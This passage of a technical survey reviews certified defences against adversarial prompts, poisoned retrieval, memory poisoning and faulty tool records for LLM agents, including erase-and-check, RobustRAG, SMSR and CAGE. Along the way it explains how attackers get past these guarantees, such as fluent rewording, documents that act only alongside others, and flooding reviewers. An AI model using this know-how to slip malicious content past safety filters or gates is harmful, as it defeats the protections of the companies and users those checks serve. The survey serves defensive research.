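A bound fitted to the success rates of known attacks is a reasonable guide to new ones if the same program produces them against the same model. But an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM has a reason to look for strings that still work after random changes, and the curve fitted to earlier attacks doesn't describe those strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the altered copies within one run of the defence, and they advise refitting the curve for each model and type of attack. Their method can help an engineer choose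 the number of copies for a known threat, but it can't establish in advance how an unknown attack will behave.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain a guarantee for every attack in a defined set. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it checks the full prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, checking after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

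If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the system rejects the attacked prompt if the filter flags P. If the filter is partly random, the probability of rejecting the attacked prompt is at least the probability that the filter flags P. This guarantee holds whether the appended tokens are nonsense or fluent prose, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

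This argument needs no noise, vote or confidence bound. One flagged version can be enough because the defender has to prevent only one kind of error, a harmful prompt that passes as safe. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. An attacker who appends tokens adds new versions to the vote, and in the worst case the filter labels all of them safe. The majority vote can therefore certify at most d/2 appended tokens, or ten when d is 20, and fewer if the filter flags only some of the shortened versions of P.

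The same idea covers additions elsewhere in the prompt but requires more checks. In insertion mode, the attacker may place one block of up to d tokens anywhere, so the system has to try removing every block of up to that length. In infusion mode, the attacker may scatter up to d tokens throughout the prompt, so the system has to try removing every combination of up to d tokens. The following table gives the number of checks for d = 20 and an attacked prompt of 36 tokens, about the length of a typical request in the paper's tests plus a 20-token attack.

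| Where the attacker may add tokens | Growth with prompt length n and limit d | Checks for n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n · d | 531 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | About 55 billion |

With several separate blocks, the number of checks grows as (nd) to the power of the number of blocks.

Kumar and colleagues built two filters, one by prompting Llama 2 and one by training DistilBERT, a small text classifier. They tested both on requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of all 520, and DistilBERT flagged 100% of the 120 held out of its training data. These are also the certified rates for erase-and-check, in every mode and for every d, because the theorem depends only on how often the filter flags the bare request.

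The certificate does provide a guarantee that the filter alone lacks. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, adding 12 tokens was enough to reduce its detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check, adding up to d tokens cannot reduce the rate.

A larger d doesn't lower the certified rate, but it takes more time and increases the risk of false alarms. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would reject 2% of safe prompts and 531 checks would reject 41%. Shortened prompts can also look more harmful than the originals. For example, erasing the last word of "How can I kill a Python process?" removes its innocent meaning. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of safe prompts and instructed Llama 2 to label short, incomplete requests as not harmful.

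Both filters accepted at least 97% of safe prompts when the system removed tokens only from the end. In insertion mode, DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% with d = 30 and took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but Llama 2 became so much slower and less accurate that its tests stopped at 12 tokens. In infusion mode, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to allow for six scattered tokens, and the safe prompts averaged only 14 tokens, while real emails and documents are many times longer.

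The test data were also easy. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which include requests to describe Halloween traditions or the life of Marie Curie. Real users also ask harmless questions about poisons, weapons and hacking, which a filter is more likely to flag. AdvBench is repetitive. Robey and colleagues counted 24 requests in it for instructions on making or using a bomb, most of them nearly identical, so some of DistilBERT's test requests probably resemble ones it saw in training. Even without this problem, 120 correct answers out of 120 would establish only that the detection rate is at least 94%, at a failure rate of 0.001.

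A faster version checks a random selection of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks of up to 20 tokens. The proof no longer applies in full, because the selection includes the request without the attack tokens only 30% of the time. Catching more than 90% depends on the filter also flagging versions with a few tokens too many or too few.

The guarantee covers text added to P, but not changes to P itself. If the filter misses a reworded request even with nothing added to it, erase-and-check has no version to find that the filter would recognise. The same is true if the harmful meaning emerges only from the whole text, for example in a long role-play scenario. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) notes that such fluent attacks fall outside the assumptions of both SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, because they contain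 no fragile or removable part.

For the payment agent, the filter would have to recognise the fraudster's plain instruction as harmful, but a sentence saying that invoices from one supplier need no purchase order looks like ordinary business correspondence. If the filter accepts it, removing other words from the email is unlikely to help. Kumar and colleagues also leave out attacks that make safe prompts look harmful, because users have no reason to get their own requests rejected. An outsider who writes to a company's agent may have a reason, since they could overload the staff who review rejections by putting an alarming sentence in each of many invoices.

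### Worst-case bounds for smoothed detectors

A third approach applies the proof for discrete noise to a safety detector. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, start from a harmful prompt and average the detector's scores over randomly altered copies. They calculate the most that an attack of a given size could lower this average. The smoothed detector is robust to attacks of that size if the average is guaranteed to stay above the threshold for flagging a prompt.

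Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a knapsack problem, which means choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Each possible altered copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of producing it from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of producing it from the attacked prompt. The worst detector corresponds to the least valuable selection with a total weight of p_A, the original average, where the selection may include a fraction of an item. They acknowledge that this restates Lee and colleagues' likelihood-ratio argument.

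If the detector can answer only yes or no, items can't be split, and the bound can be slightly stronger. But finding the best selection can take exponential time, so all the reported certificates use the version that allows fractions.

For noise that hides each token independently with probability β, the calculation reduces to a short formula. After an attack replaces r tokens, the average score is at least

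p_A − (1 − β^r)

If the noise hides 80% of the tokens and the detector's average score on the original request is 0.95, the average stays at or above 0.59 after two token replacements and 0.46 after three. With a threshold of one half, the certificate therefore covers two replacements. A typical AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, so the detector would have to recognise the request from about three visible tokens.

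For the same p_A, replacing tokens at random gives a certificate at least as large as hiding them does, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. Hiding may still do better in practice, as Levine and Feizi found for images, because it usually gives a higher p_A.

With random replacement and GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues certified AdvBench requests against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could replace tokens only in a padded region at the end. These certificates assume nothing about how an attack works or how fragile it is. Like other certificates for replacements, they do not cover attacks that change the prompt's length beyond what the padding allows.

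The same framework could certify a model's answers instead of a detector's verdict. One approach is to prove that the model will not begin its answer with "Sure", the opening that many automated attacks try to force. To rule this out as the most likely first word, Chen and colleagues require its probability to stay below one divided by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the hiding formula could certify a single replaced token only if the noise hid all but one in 50,000 input tokens. An attacker could also aim for a different opening. Alternatively, a judge could assess complete answers, as Seferis and colleagues do for images. Chen and colleagues expect useful certificates of this kind to be hard to obtain, and they report results only for detectors.

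They also tested the defences against a strong attack with full access to the model and the defence. On 50 AdvBench requests, the defences without randomness, such as filters for unnatural text and added safety instructions, refused at most 2%. The attack was much more successful when it targeted the whole defended system than when it targeted the underlying model alone (88% against 8% in one comparison). SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the requests, and two defences that randomly replaced or hid tokens refused 80% to 88%.

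Chen and colleagues warn that these higher figures do not prove robustness, because random alterations obstruct the attacker's search, which may then miss attacks that would succeed. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem earlier with image defences.

A long suffix may make a harmful prompt harmless. For example, it could ask the model to refuse the preceding request and explain why it is dangerous. A good detector should accept the resulting prompt, but a certificate that covers every suffix of that length would require the detector to flag it. Erase-and-check flags it whenever the suffix has at most d tokens and the filter recognises the preceding request as harmful.

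## What can be certified about retrieved documents and stored memory?

An attacker who gets a document into an agent's database can write anything in it, at any length. Certificates for this setting therefore measure an attack by how many documents or memory entries the attacker controls, instead of how many words, and allow any text in those entries. The published guarantees mostly cover one or a few malicious entries among ten or twenty. The proofs all assume a limit on how many malicious entries reach the model.

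### Why whole entries are easier to certify

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database for the passages most relevant to a query and adds them to the model's prompt. The payment agent might retrieve purchase orders, supplier records and earlier emails.

A fraudulent email of three paragraphs adds a couple of hundred words, far more than any word-level certificate covers, but it is only one change if the certificate counts entries. Hiding that entry removes all of the attacker's text and leaves the other documents readable, whereas deleting random words damages every document. The ablation formula for hidden words also applies to hidden entries. If the system retrieves 20 entries and shows the model five at random, a single malicious entry appears in a quarter of the samples.

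Partitioning gives a similar guarantee without random sampling, so the guarantee has no sampling error. The system divides the entries into fixed groups, runs the model once on each group and combines the answers. A malicious entry can affect only its own group's answer.

### One answer per passage

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) uses partition. It usually retrieves ten passages and has the model answer the query from each one separately.

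For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the answers it gets from each passage. Suppose an attacker inserts k′ passages into the top ten and pushes out the k′ lowest-ranked ones. The answers from the other 10 − k′ passages stay the same, so if the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among them, the inserted passages cannot overturn it. With one malicious passage, a 6–3 split among the nine unaffected answers is safe, but a 5–4 split could become a tie. An attacker who can rewrite any k′ passages can also take a vote from the leader with each one, so the lead before the attack must exceed 2k′.

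For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the query from these keywords alone. A malicious passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. To certify a query, Xiang and colleagues identify the keywords whose inclusion the attacker could control, generate a final answer for every combination of them, and take the worst answer.

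The printed certification procedure considers only keywords from answers based on non-malicious passages, which is sound if the threshold for keyword mentions is higher than the number of malicious passages. In the short-answer tests, the threshold is a fifth of the number of passages that yield an answer, up to three. When only five passages yield an answer, the threshold is one mention, so a single malicious passage can introduce a keyword. Unless the implementation rejects such cases, the certificates for them are invalid.

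The other version works token by token. It adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages, and each passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total. If the top two totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages. The certification procedure traces every reply an attacker could cause, branching wherever two tokens are possible. This accounts for how each token depends on earlier ones, but certification fails if the attacker can force an arbitrary token at any step.

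The table gives results for two models with seven billion parameters, with one malicious passage among ten. Each dataset supplied 100 queries, except the biography dataset, which supplied 50. A language model assigned the biography scores, and the table leaves out those that Xiang and colleagues estimated from a sample of possible replies.

| Task | Result without an attack | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
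| Multiple choice, RealtimeQA | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 62–65 | 42–51 |

These certificates guarantee that an answer stays correct, so computing them requires a reference answer to compare with every possible answer, as well as the honest passages to start from. A company handling a live query has neither a reference answer nor a set of passages it knows to be honest. For a multiple-choice vote, it can still check whether the leading answer is more than 2k′ votes ahead among the answers received. If so, k′ malicious passages did not decide the result.

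*Through the Stealth Lens (2025)* points out that isolation fails on questions whose answer depends on several documents. The payment agent, for example, has to compare an invoice with a purchase order and a supplier record, and none of the three is enough for a decision on its own. Putting more documents in each group would help, but it would leave fewer groups to vote.

### Choosing documents that agree

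*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to select documents. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, and gives them to the first model together.

If the checker makes no errors, all honest answers agree, and every malicious answer contradicts them, this method selects exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. Any consistent set that includes a malicious document must leave out all the honest ones, so it is smaller.

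Shen and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect checker, the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided at most a fifth are malicious. But the rate of false contradictions between honest answers must also be below 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. This limit is 6.25% for eight honest documents and 1.25% for 40.

The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, but an attacker can make them coincide by writing one evasive document. If the right answer is A, a document that leads the model to answer "A or B" may contradict none of the honest answers. Shen and colleagues tried this with 50 retrieved documents and the malicious one ranked first. The malicious document entered the final selection for 72% of queries, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall further, because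 the model usually chose A when it saw the documents together.

Even the 61% is much higher than the theory might suggest. With 50 documents, the system draws 20 random pairs, favouring higher-ranked documents, and looks for agreement among the 20 answers. In a worked example, malicious documents carry 10% of the sampling weight, and the calculated chance of a robust result is 97.9%. The top-ranked document had about the same weight in the tests. But the example assumes that up to almost half of the pairs can contain malicious text, which the proofs allow only if the checker is perfect. The limit for an imperfect checker is one-fifth, and the same formula then requires about 19,000 pairs instead of 20. Many of the honest documents were also irrelevant, and the system discards pairs that yield no answer, so the malicious document appears in a larger share of the remaining pairs.

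In practice the method kept more of the model's ability than RobustRAG did. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it scored 80 out of 100 on biographies without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG's keyword version, and 78 under a prompt injection in the top-ranked document. But the final prompt contains the selected documents in full, so an attacker could write one whose malicious instructions take effect only when the prompt also contains other documents. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover this attack. RobustRAG's final step, by contrast, never gives the model several passages together if each group holds only one.

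*PRA-RAG (2026)* certifies a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. As with other certificates based on semantic distance, a small shift could still change the answer.

### How many malicious passages reach the model?

A few malicious texts in a large database can make up a large share of the passages the model receives. In *PoisonedRAG (2024)*, five malicious texts per question produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the database held 2.68 million clean texts. The attacker writes them to match the question, so the search ranks them highly. As *Architecture Matters (2026)* notes, the system in those experiments retrieved five passages, so the malicious texts could fill the whole context. When they do, voting among the passages cannot recover the right answer.

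Even a few malicious passages may outnumber the useful ones. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the documents retrieved for their test questions, or about two or three in ten, contained the correct answer word for word. Xiang and colleagues state that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones. RobustRAG's certified accuracy reaches zero when five of ten passages are malicious.

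The limit is most plausible for web search, where getting several pages into the top results takes effort. It is less plausible for a mailbox, because a fraudster can send the payment agent ten emails as easily as one.

### Memory that persists between users

Many agents store notes on past interactions and retrieve them later, sometimes for other users. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, warn that one malicious write can influence such an agent for a long time. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, report that an earlier attack using only ordinary queries got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal 70% of the time under idealised conditions.

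*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a defence with two parts. First, a server cryptographically signs every entry that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. This stops an intruder who writes directly to the database. In tests, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

The signature does not stop a malicious user, because the agent records that user's claims and the server signs them. For this case, SMSR retrieves 20 signed entries and runs the model five times, each time with five of them drawn at random. A judge labels each response "correct", "malicious" or "neither". The system returns a response with the most frequent label.

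Suppose one of the 20 entries is malicious. A random sample of five leaves it out with probability

C(19,5) / C(20,5) = 15/20 = 0.75

In the worst case, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever it sees the entry. A malicious majority then requires the entry to appear in at least three of the five runs, which has probability

10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

Sharma tested this setting on questions about an invented company's policies, such as its spending limits. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%). In a smaller store of ten honest entries and one malicious one, each sample includes the malicious entry 45% of the time. The bound rises to 41.5%, and the measured success rate was 37.8%.

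Like SmoothLLM's defence probability, the 10.4% applies separately to each query, so the chance of at least one false answer over ten queries on the poisoned topic can reach 66%. With 33 runs and a strict majority rule, the bound for one malicious entry falls below 0.1%. If three of the 20 entries are malicious, 60% of samples contain at least one of them, so additional runs raise the bound.

### Does the proof match the algorithm?

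Sharma's theorem bounds the chance of a malicious majority, but the algorithm returns the label with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half of them. If two of the five runs are malicious and the other three split into two "correct" and one "neither", the vote is tied 2–2. The algorithm does not specify how to break the tie. The table shows the effect if ties go to the attacker and honest responses split in the least favourable way.

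| Entries retrieved | Malicious entries | Bound for a majority | Bound if ties go to the attacker | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 36.7% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | 74.0% | – |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 75.1% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 80.0% |

With seven runs, the attacker can win outright on a 3–2–2 split, without needing a tie. Sharma gives a bound of 7.1%, but the bound for the algorithm as written is 24.4%. Merging "correct" and "neither" into a single label would remove the discrepancy.

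The proof also assumes that a sample without malicious entries never yields a malicious label. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) offers a rough check from a different task, fact verification with a small Llama model. The model was fooled in 0.4% of cases with no corrupted passages, 36% with one and 72% with three. An error rate of 0.4% on clean samples would raise the bound only from 10.4% to 10.7%, but a 5% error rate, from the model or the judge, would raise it to 14.7%.

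The judge is a larger problem because the algorithm gives it only the query and the response. Neither shows whether an invented company's spending limit is $5,000 or $50,000, so a deployed judge would need another source for the correct answer. That source would make the vote unnecessary, as an accurate judge would in SmoothLLM. Sharma reports that two Claude models agreed on 97.6% of 84 labels, but did not compare those labels with human ones.

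Hiding entries also hides true information. If only one of 20 entries contains the right answer, the model sees it in a quarter of the runs, and the right answer wins a majority 10.4% of the time. The vote can't distinguish a lone true entry, such as a supplier's genuine change of address, from a lone false one.

Sharma reports that accuracy on clean queries fell from 90% to 85%. These figures come from 80 trials across four configurations. If the trials were divided equally, the difference is one answer out of 20. The trials seem to have used the ten-entry store, where each sample includes half of the memory, so it is unclear how much accuracy would fall with the larger store.

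An uncertified alternative did better against the attack. It compares the model's answers with and without memory and falls back on the answer without memory when the two diverge. With one malicious entry in the larger store, it let through 3.8% of attacks. Sharma calls the two defences comparable because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a difference of 17 successful attacks against 36, in 450 trials each, is unlikely to be due to chance. The fallback also defeats the purpose of memory, since the model alone cannot know the company's policies.

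### Why exact wording favours the attacker

SMSR votes on labels because a vote on exact wording can let a minority win. Suppose two of five runs see the malicious entry and both return "The limit is $50,000", while the other three give honest answers in three different wordings. The malicious reply wins with two votes, because each honest reply has only one.

Sharma calls this the consistent-minority effect. It arises because the attacker plants one specific claim, while honest replies, especially admissions of not knowing, vary in wording. In a single pass through 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93% of them when the system counted responses by exact text and in 13% when it counted the same responses by label. The 13% was low by chance, since the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%. Counting by label seems to reduce the success rate by a factor of about 2.5.

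Grouping replies by meaning, as Seferis and colleagues do, would also put honest replies that differ only in wording into the same group, without needing a judge who knows which answer is true. The attacker would still benefit if the honest replies differed in meaning.

### Can a filter certify by content alone?

Sharma presents a theorem that no filter can give a useful certificate at retrieval time without evidence of where an entry came from (provenance). The theorem covers deterministic filters that accept or reject each entry based on its text and the query. The proof assumes that for any query there is fluent text whose embedding is as similar to the query's as the attacker wants. The attacker adds a false claim to a long text of this kind. This addition supposedly changes the embedding very little, and the filter accepts the result.

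The assumption about embeddings is fairly harmless, because a fluent query is itself such a text. The next step needs more support, since Sharma does not prove for any real embedding model that a false claim in a long text has so little effect. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because high similarity gets an entry past a relevance test, but a filter may apply other tests. A filter that rejects every entry is perfectly safe, and one that accepts only texts on an approved list can be both safe and useful.

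If two entries are identical except that one gives a limit of $5,000 and the other $50,000, a filter that sees one entry at a time and has no other information cannot determine which is true, so it must accept both or reject both. Sharma's experiments are consistent with this: fluent false policies passed a filter based on keywords, entropy and unusual meaning every time.

This argument doesn't apply to methods that compare entries. ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions between documents, and *RAGSentinel (2026)* removes documents whose internal representations in a separate model are outliers. Their guarantees need no provenance but assume that most of the documents are benign, and *RAGSentinel* also assumes that the attacker has no access to the separate model. As Sharma notes, the theorem doesn't cover SMSR's own random sampling either. SMSR's formula uses only the number of malicious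 entries. Signatures make a limit on that number more credible, because the company can trace entries to accounts and restrict how much each account writes.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, warns that an agent can lose track of where a memory entry came from. If the agent summarises an untrusted message, or a trusted tool repeats it, the result looks trustworthy. An attacker can also create several entries that appear to confirm one another. Louck's defence bases an entry's authority to trigger an action on its original source, and supports this with machine-checked proofs. For the payment agent, such a rule could stop a supplier's note from authorising a payment however many times the agent had summarised it, but it would not establish whether the note was true.

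### Poisoned training data

The partition argument also works for training examples, and Ghitu and Wicker use it to certify generated text. For an agent's choice of tools, they split 50,000 examples into 500 groups, fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on each group, and let the 500 copies vote. An attacker who alters k examples can change at most k votes, so the result is safe if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

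For the median test case, Ghitu and Wicker certified that an attacker could alter up to 249 training examples, about 0.5% of the training set, without making the system call a different valid tool. With 500 votes, this number could not be much larger, because changing 250 votes can overturn even a unanimous result. The system chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, up from 40% without fine-tuning, so many of the certified choices may be wrong.

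Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per query instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers of each copy made queries about six times faster, but reduced the median radius to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so an attacker who poisoned that model's pretraining data could influence every vote. The guarantee also doesn't cover malicious text that the finished agent reads.

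## What can be certified about tool choice and tool results?

An agent that uses tools has to choose a tool and then decide whether to act on the result. A proof about tool results can cover every small error in a structured record. The guarantee is weaker for tool choice, where the most detailed published study of attacks on a running agent proves only how often agents fail against one declared type of attack.

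### A gate that does not read the text

The gate in CAGE (Delattre et al., July 2026) must wait for the tool's result before deciding on an action, because the same action may be safe after one result and unsafe after another. The result changed whether the action was safe in 43% to 46% of simulated pairs of cases with the same proposed action and record format. A classifier that decided before the tool call was wrong in 28% to 33% of cases, compared with less than 1% for one that used the result.

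Another option would be to smooth a classifier that reads the agent's whole transcript. Delattre and colleagues call this infeasible because transcripts are high-dimensional and discrete, and their meaning is unstable. They offer no proof, but results for text classifiers support their claim. The certificates for those classifiers cover a few changed words, while a transcript may contain thousands of words written by an outsider.

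A structured record is much easier to handle because it holds only a few numbers, such as a risk score and an amount, and a few categories, such as the name of the source. If one category may be wrong, the gate must check only 8 to 18 combinations in the paper's tests. The numbers also suit Gaussian noise. In a record with four numerical fields, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 has a typical total length of 0.2, twice the change of 0.10 that CAGE covers. For an ImageNet picture, the noise is nearly 400 times as long as a certified radius of 0.5.

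The gate reads no free text, so its protection against injected instructions comes from its design and needs no theorem. This protection does not cover the agent's own choices. When poisoned tool descriptions steered the agent to a tool for a different kind of action, the rate of unsafe actions was still 31%.

### Two safe errors that are unsafe together

The remaining danger is an error in the record. A cache may supply an old source label, or a score may have changed since the tool calculated it. In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46, recorded as coming from a credit check. The policy approves scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. Suppose that the source label may be wrong and that the true score may be up to 0.10 higher or lower.

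| True source | True score | Limit | Approval is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check | 0.46 | 0.60 | safe |
| Credit check | 0.56 | 0.60 | safe |
| Sanctions screen | 0.46 | 0.52 | safe |
| Sanctions screen | 0.56 | 0.52 | unsafe |

A certificate for the score alone or the label alone would pass this record, but approval is unsafe if both the score and the label are wrong.

For the general proof, let x be the score, q the limit, Δ the amount by which a wrong label lowers the limit, and ε the largest error in the score.

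- Approval survives every error in the score alone if x ≤ q − ε.
- It survives the wrong label alone if x ≤ q − Δ.
- It fails under some combination of the two if x > q − Δ − ε.

All three conditions hold for scores above q − Δ − ε and up to the smaller of q − ε and q − Δ. This range is min(Δ, ε) wide, so it exists whenever both errors are possible. In the example, it runs from 0.42 to 0.50. Delattre and colleagues therefore conclude that separate certificates for categories and numbers do not combine into a joint one, and call a record in this range a joint-gap witness.

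The theorem involves no noise or sampling, so better estimates cannot remove the problem. Delattre and colleagues prove a related result for the joint smoothing of text and images, showing that, in general, no pair of separate thresholds can reproduce the worst-case classifier.

### Checking every category

CAGE lists every combination of categories that the record might really have, tests the whole range of numbers for each, and allows the action only if every test passes. In the example, the credit-check test passes because 0.56 is below 0.60. The sanctions test fails because 0.56 is above 0.52, so CAGE refuses the action and sends the case to a person.

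Listing the categories introduces no sampling error. Delattre and colleagues argue that adding random noise to categories would be worthwhile only if there were too many combinations to list and the gate were a model whose internals nobody could inspect.

No other method could approve the transaction under the same guarantee, because any gate that is safe under every covered error must refuse each record that such an error could make unsafe. In this example, that means every score above 0.42. The company can reduce refusals only by making the possible errors smaller, for instance by using fresher data.

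### Policy certificates and gate certificates

CAGE can test the numbers in three ways. If the company has written its policy as linear limits for each category, CAGE-Exact checks the policy itself. For a rule w·x ≤ b, the most harmful change of length ε points in the direction of w, so the rule holds throughout the range exactly when

w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b

For example, if two fields must sum to at most 1, then ‖w‖ = √2. With ε = 0.10, CAGE-Exact approves only records in which the two fields sum to at most 0.859.

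A company that has only examples of past decisions must train a gate on them. CAGE-Lip uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than the distance its input moves. A positive output means "allow". If the output is above 0.10 for every combination of categories, moving the numerical inputs by a distance of 0.10 cannot make it negative.

CAGE-RS can smooth any trained gate. It usually runs the gate on 2,000 noisy copies for each combination of categories, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, and applies the Gaussian formula used for images. The standard setting requires 90% of votes to still be "safe" after the worst change the guarantee covers. When the noise level and the size of the change are both 0.10, the share before the change must be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 1), or 98.9%. With nine combinations, the gate can label at most six of the 2,000 copies for each combination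 unsafe.

Raising the required share to 95% makes approval impossible with this many copies. The share before the change would then have to be 99.59%, but with eight combinations, even 2,000 unanimous votes for each establish only 99.55%. This probably explains why CAGE-RS approved nothing at that setting in any of the three domains tested.

The next table compares the methods on cases labelled by Open Policy Agent, a program that runs policies written as code. The last column counts only actions that are safe throughout the declared range. Complete verification, which searches a small trained gate exhaustively, is too slow for live use but shows how much the faster tests miss.

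| Method | What it certifies | Time per decision | Share of robustly safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Exact | The written policy | Under 0.001 ms | 100% |
| CAGE-Lip | The trained gate | 7–17 ms | 32–37% |
| CAGE-RS, 10,000 copies | The smoothed gate | 61–132 ms | 32–34% |
| Complete verification | The trained gate | About 1,700 ms | 100% |

With 2,000 copies, CAGE-RS allowed only 13% to 19% in a similar comparison. It keeps a larger distance from the limit than the policy requires. If a trained gate matched the policy perfectly, CAGE-Exact would approve sanctions scores up to 0.42 in the worked example, but CAGE-RS would approve them only up to about 0.29.

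Even a completely verified gate can approve unsafe actions. In one domain, 0.85% of the actions the gate approved were unsafe under the policy, because the gate had learned the policy imperfectly and the verifier certified its mistakes.

The difference is much larger when nobody can write the policy down. In one test, Delattre and colleagues trained gates to predict which card payments in a public dataset were fraudulent, which the gates did only moderately well. An attacker who could change the record within the declared limits got 41% of fraudulent payments past CAGE-Lip, compared with about 48% past an uncertified gate. CAGE-RS let through 4.4%, but it approved only 40% of legitimate payments, while CAGE-Lip approved 72%. Both gates' certificates were valid, but the gates approve some fraud even when nobody has altered the record.

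### What happened in the tests

Joint-gap witnesses made up 3.5% to 12% of cases in the paper's main settings. To compare gates, Delattre and colleagues collected 6,032 real card transactions that a written policy would approve as received but that some covered error would make unsafe. A gate that applies the policy only to the record as received approves all of them by definition. A 32-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge approved 92%. When the prompt specified the possible errors and asked about the worst case, the model approved 44% on average, but its approval rate ranged from 0% to 100% across three wordings of the same instruction.

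CAGE-Exact and CAGE-RS approved none of these transactions. CAGE-Lip approved 1.5% of them. Of all its approvals in that run, 8.2% were unsafe under some covered error. As with complete verification, the cause was that the gate had learned the policy imperfectly.

In the five main settings, which included card payments, server monitoring and financial regulation, no certified approval was unsafe within the declared limits. For CAGE-Exact, this follows from the proof if the program is correct, and a comparison with Open Policy Agent on 200,000 records found no mismatch. The absence of unsafe approvals is weaker evidence for learned gates. One of those results is based on only eight approvals, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 32%.

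The gap also led to real actions in running software. Marble, an open-source engine for detecting fraud and money laundering, recorded unsafe approvals in all 100 joint-gap cases without CAGE and in none with it. CAGE also let through all 100 safe transactions used for comparison. In a simulated finance agent, separate certificates for categories and numbers let through as many unsafe payments as no gate.

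Safety requires more human review. CAGE-Exact cleared 57% of ordinary card transactions and 46% of cases in server data without a person. The learned versions cleared between 2% and 14% in their settings. An attacker can force more reviews by submitting cases close to the limit. In one simulation, this raised the share sent to review from 41% to 99%, although it produced no unsafe approvals.

It is unclear how often real companies face this problem. Most of the tested policies were written for the experiments. The best outside example is a set of French social-housing rules whose income ceiling depends on the applicant's zone. Checking only the record as received would grant housing in all 1,773 joint-gap cases, and CAGE-Exact would grant it in none. But a zone describes the applicant, whereas the theorem's main example depends on which system produced the score. Delattre and colleagues searched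 public tool registries for documented rules of that kind and found none among 31 candidates.

### Errors larger than the declared limits

The guarantee depends on choosing realistic limits for the errors. Delattre and colleagues set theirs by introducing faults into the software that assembles records. A wrong source label, a wrong policy version and a change of environment each altered one category. After the usual validation, 95% of the remaining numerical errors were below 0.10.

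Old data soon exceed that limit. When the system reused a score for the same payment card, the 95th percentile of the change in the score passed 0.10 after about ten seconds. The share of unsafe approvals in the whole system rose from 1.8% at one minute to 7.1% at 120 days. A finer test found a rate of 3% to 5% at 30 to 90 seconds, higher than the 1.8% first measured at one minute. When errors were within the limits, the rate of unsafe approvals stayed at zero throughout. The paper recommends recalculating scores inside the agent's loop.

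Protection weakens quickly once errors exceed the limits. When the numerical error could reach 0.11 instead of 0.10, between 5% and 8% of certified approvals became unsafe in two domains. With two wrong categories, the figures were 13% and 30%. CAGE-Lip can cover two wrong categories in advance, but in one test this raised the number of combinations from 8 to 24 and cut the share of robustly safe actions it allowed from 59% to 51%.

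Irrelevant numerical fields can also make a trained gate agree with the policy less often. When only five of 100 fields mattered, the gate agreed with the policy 74% of the time, and restricting it to those five raised agreement to 98%. A company is therefore better off extracting the few fields its policy uses than certifying the whole record.

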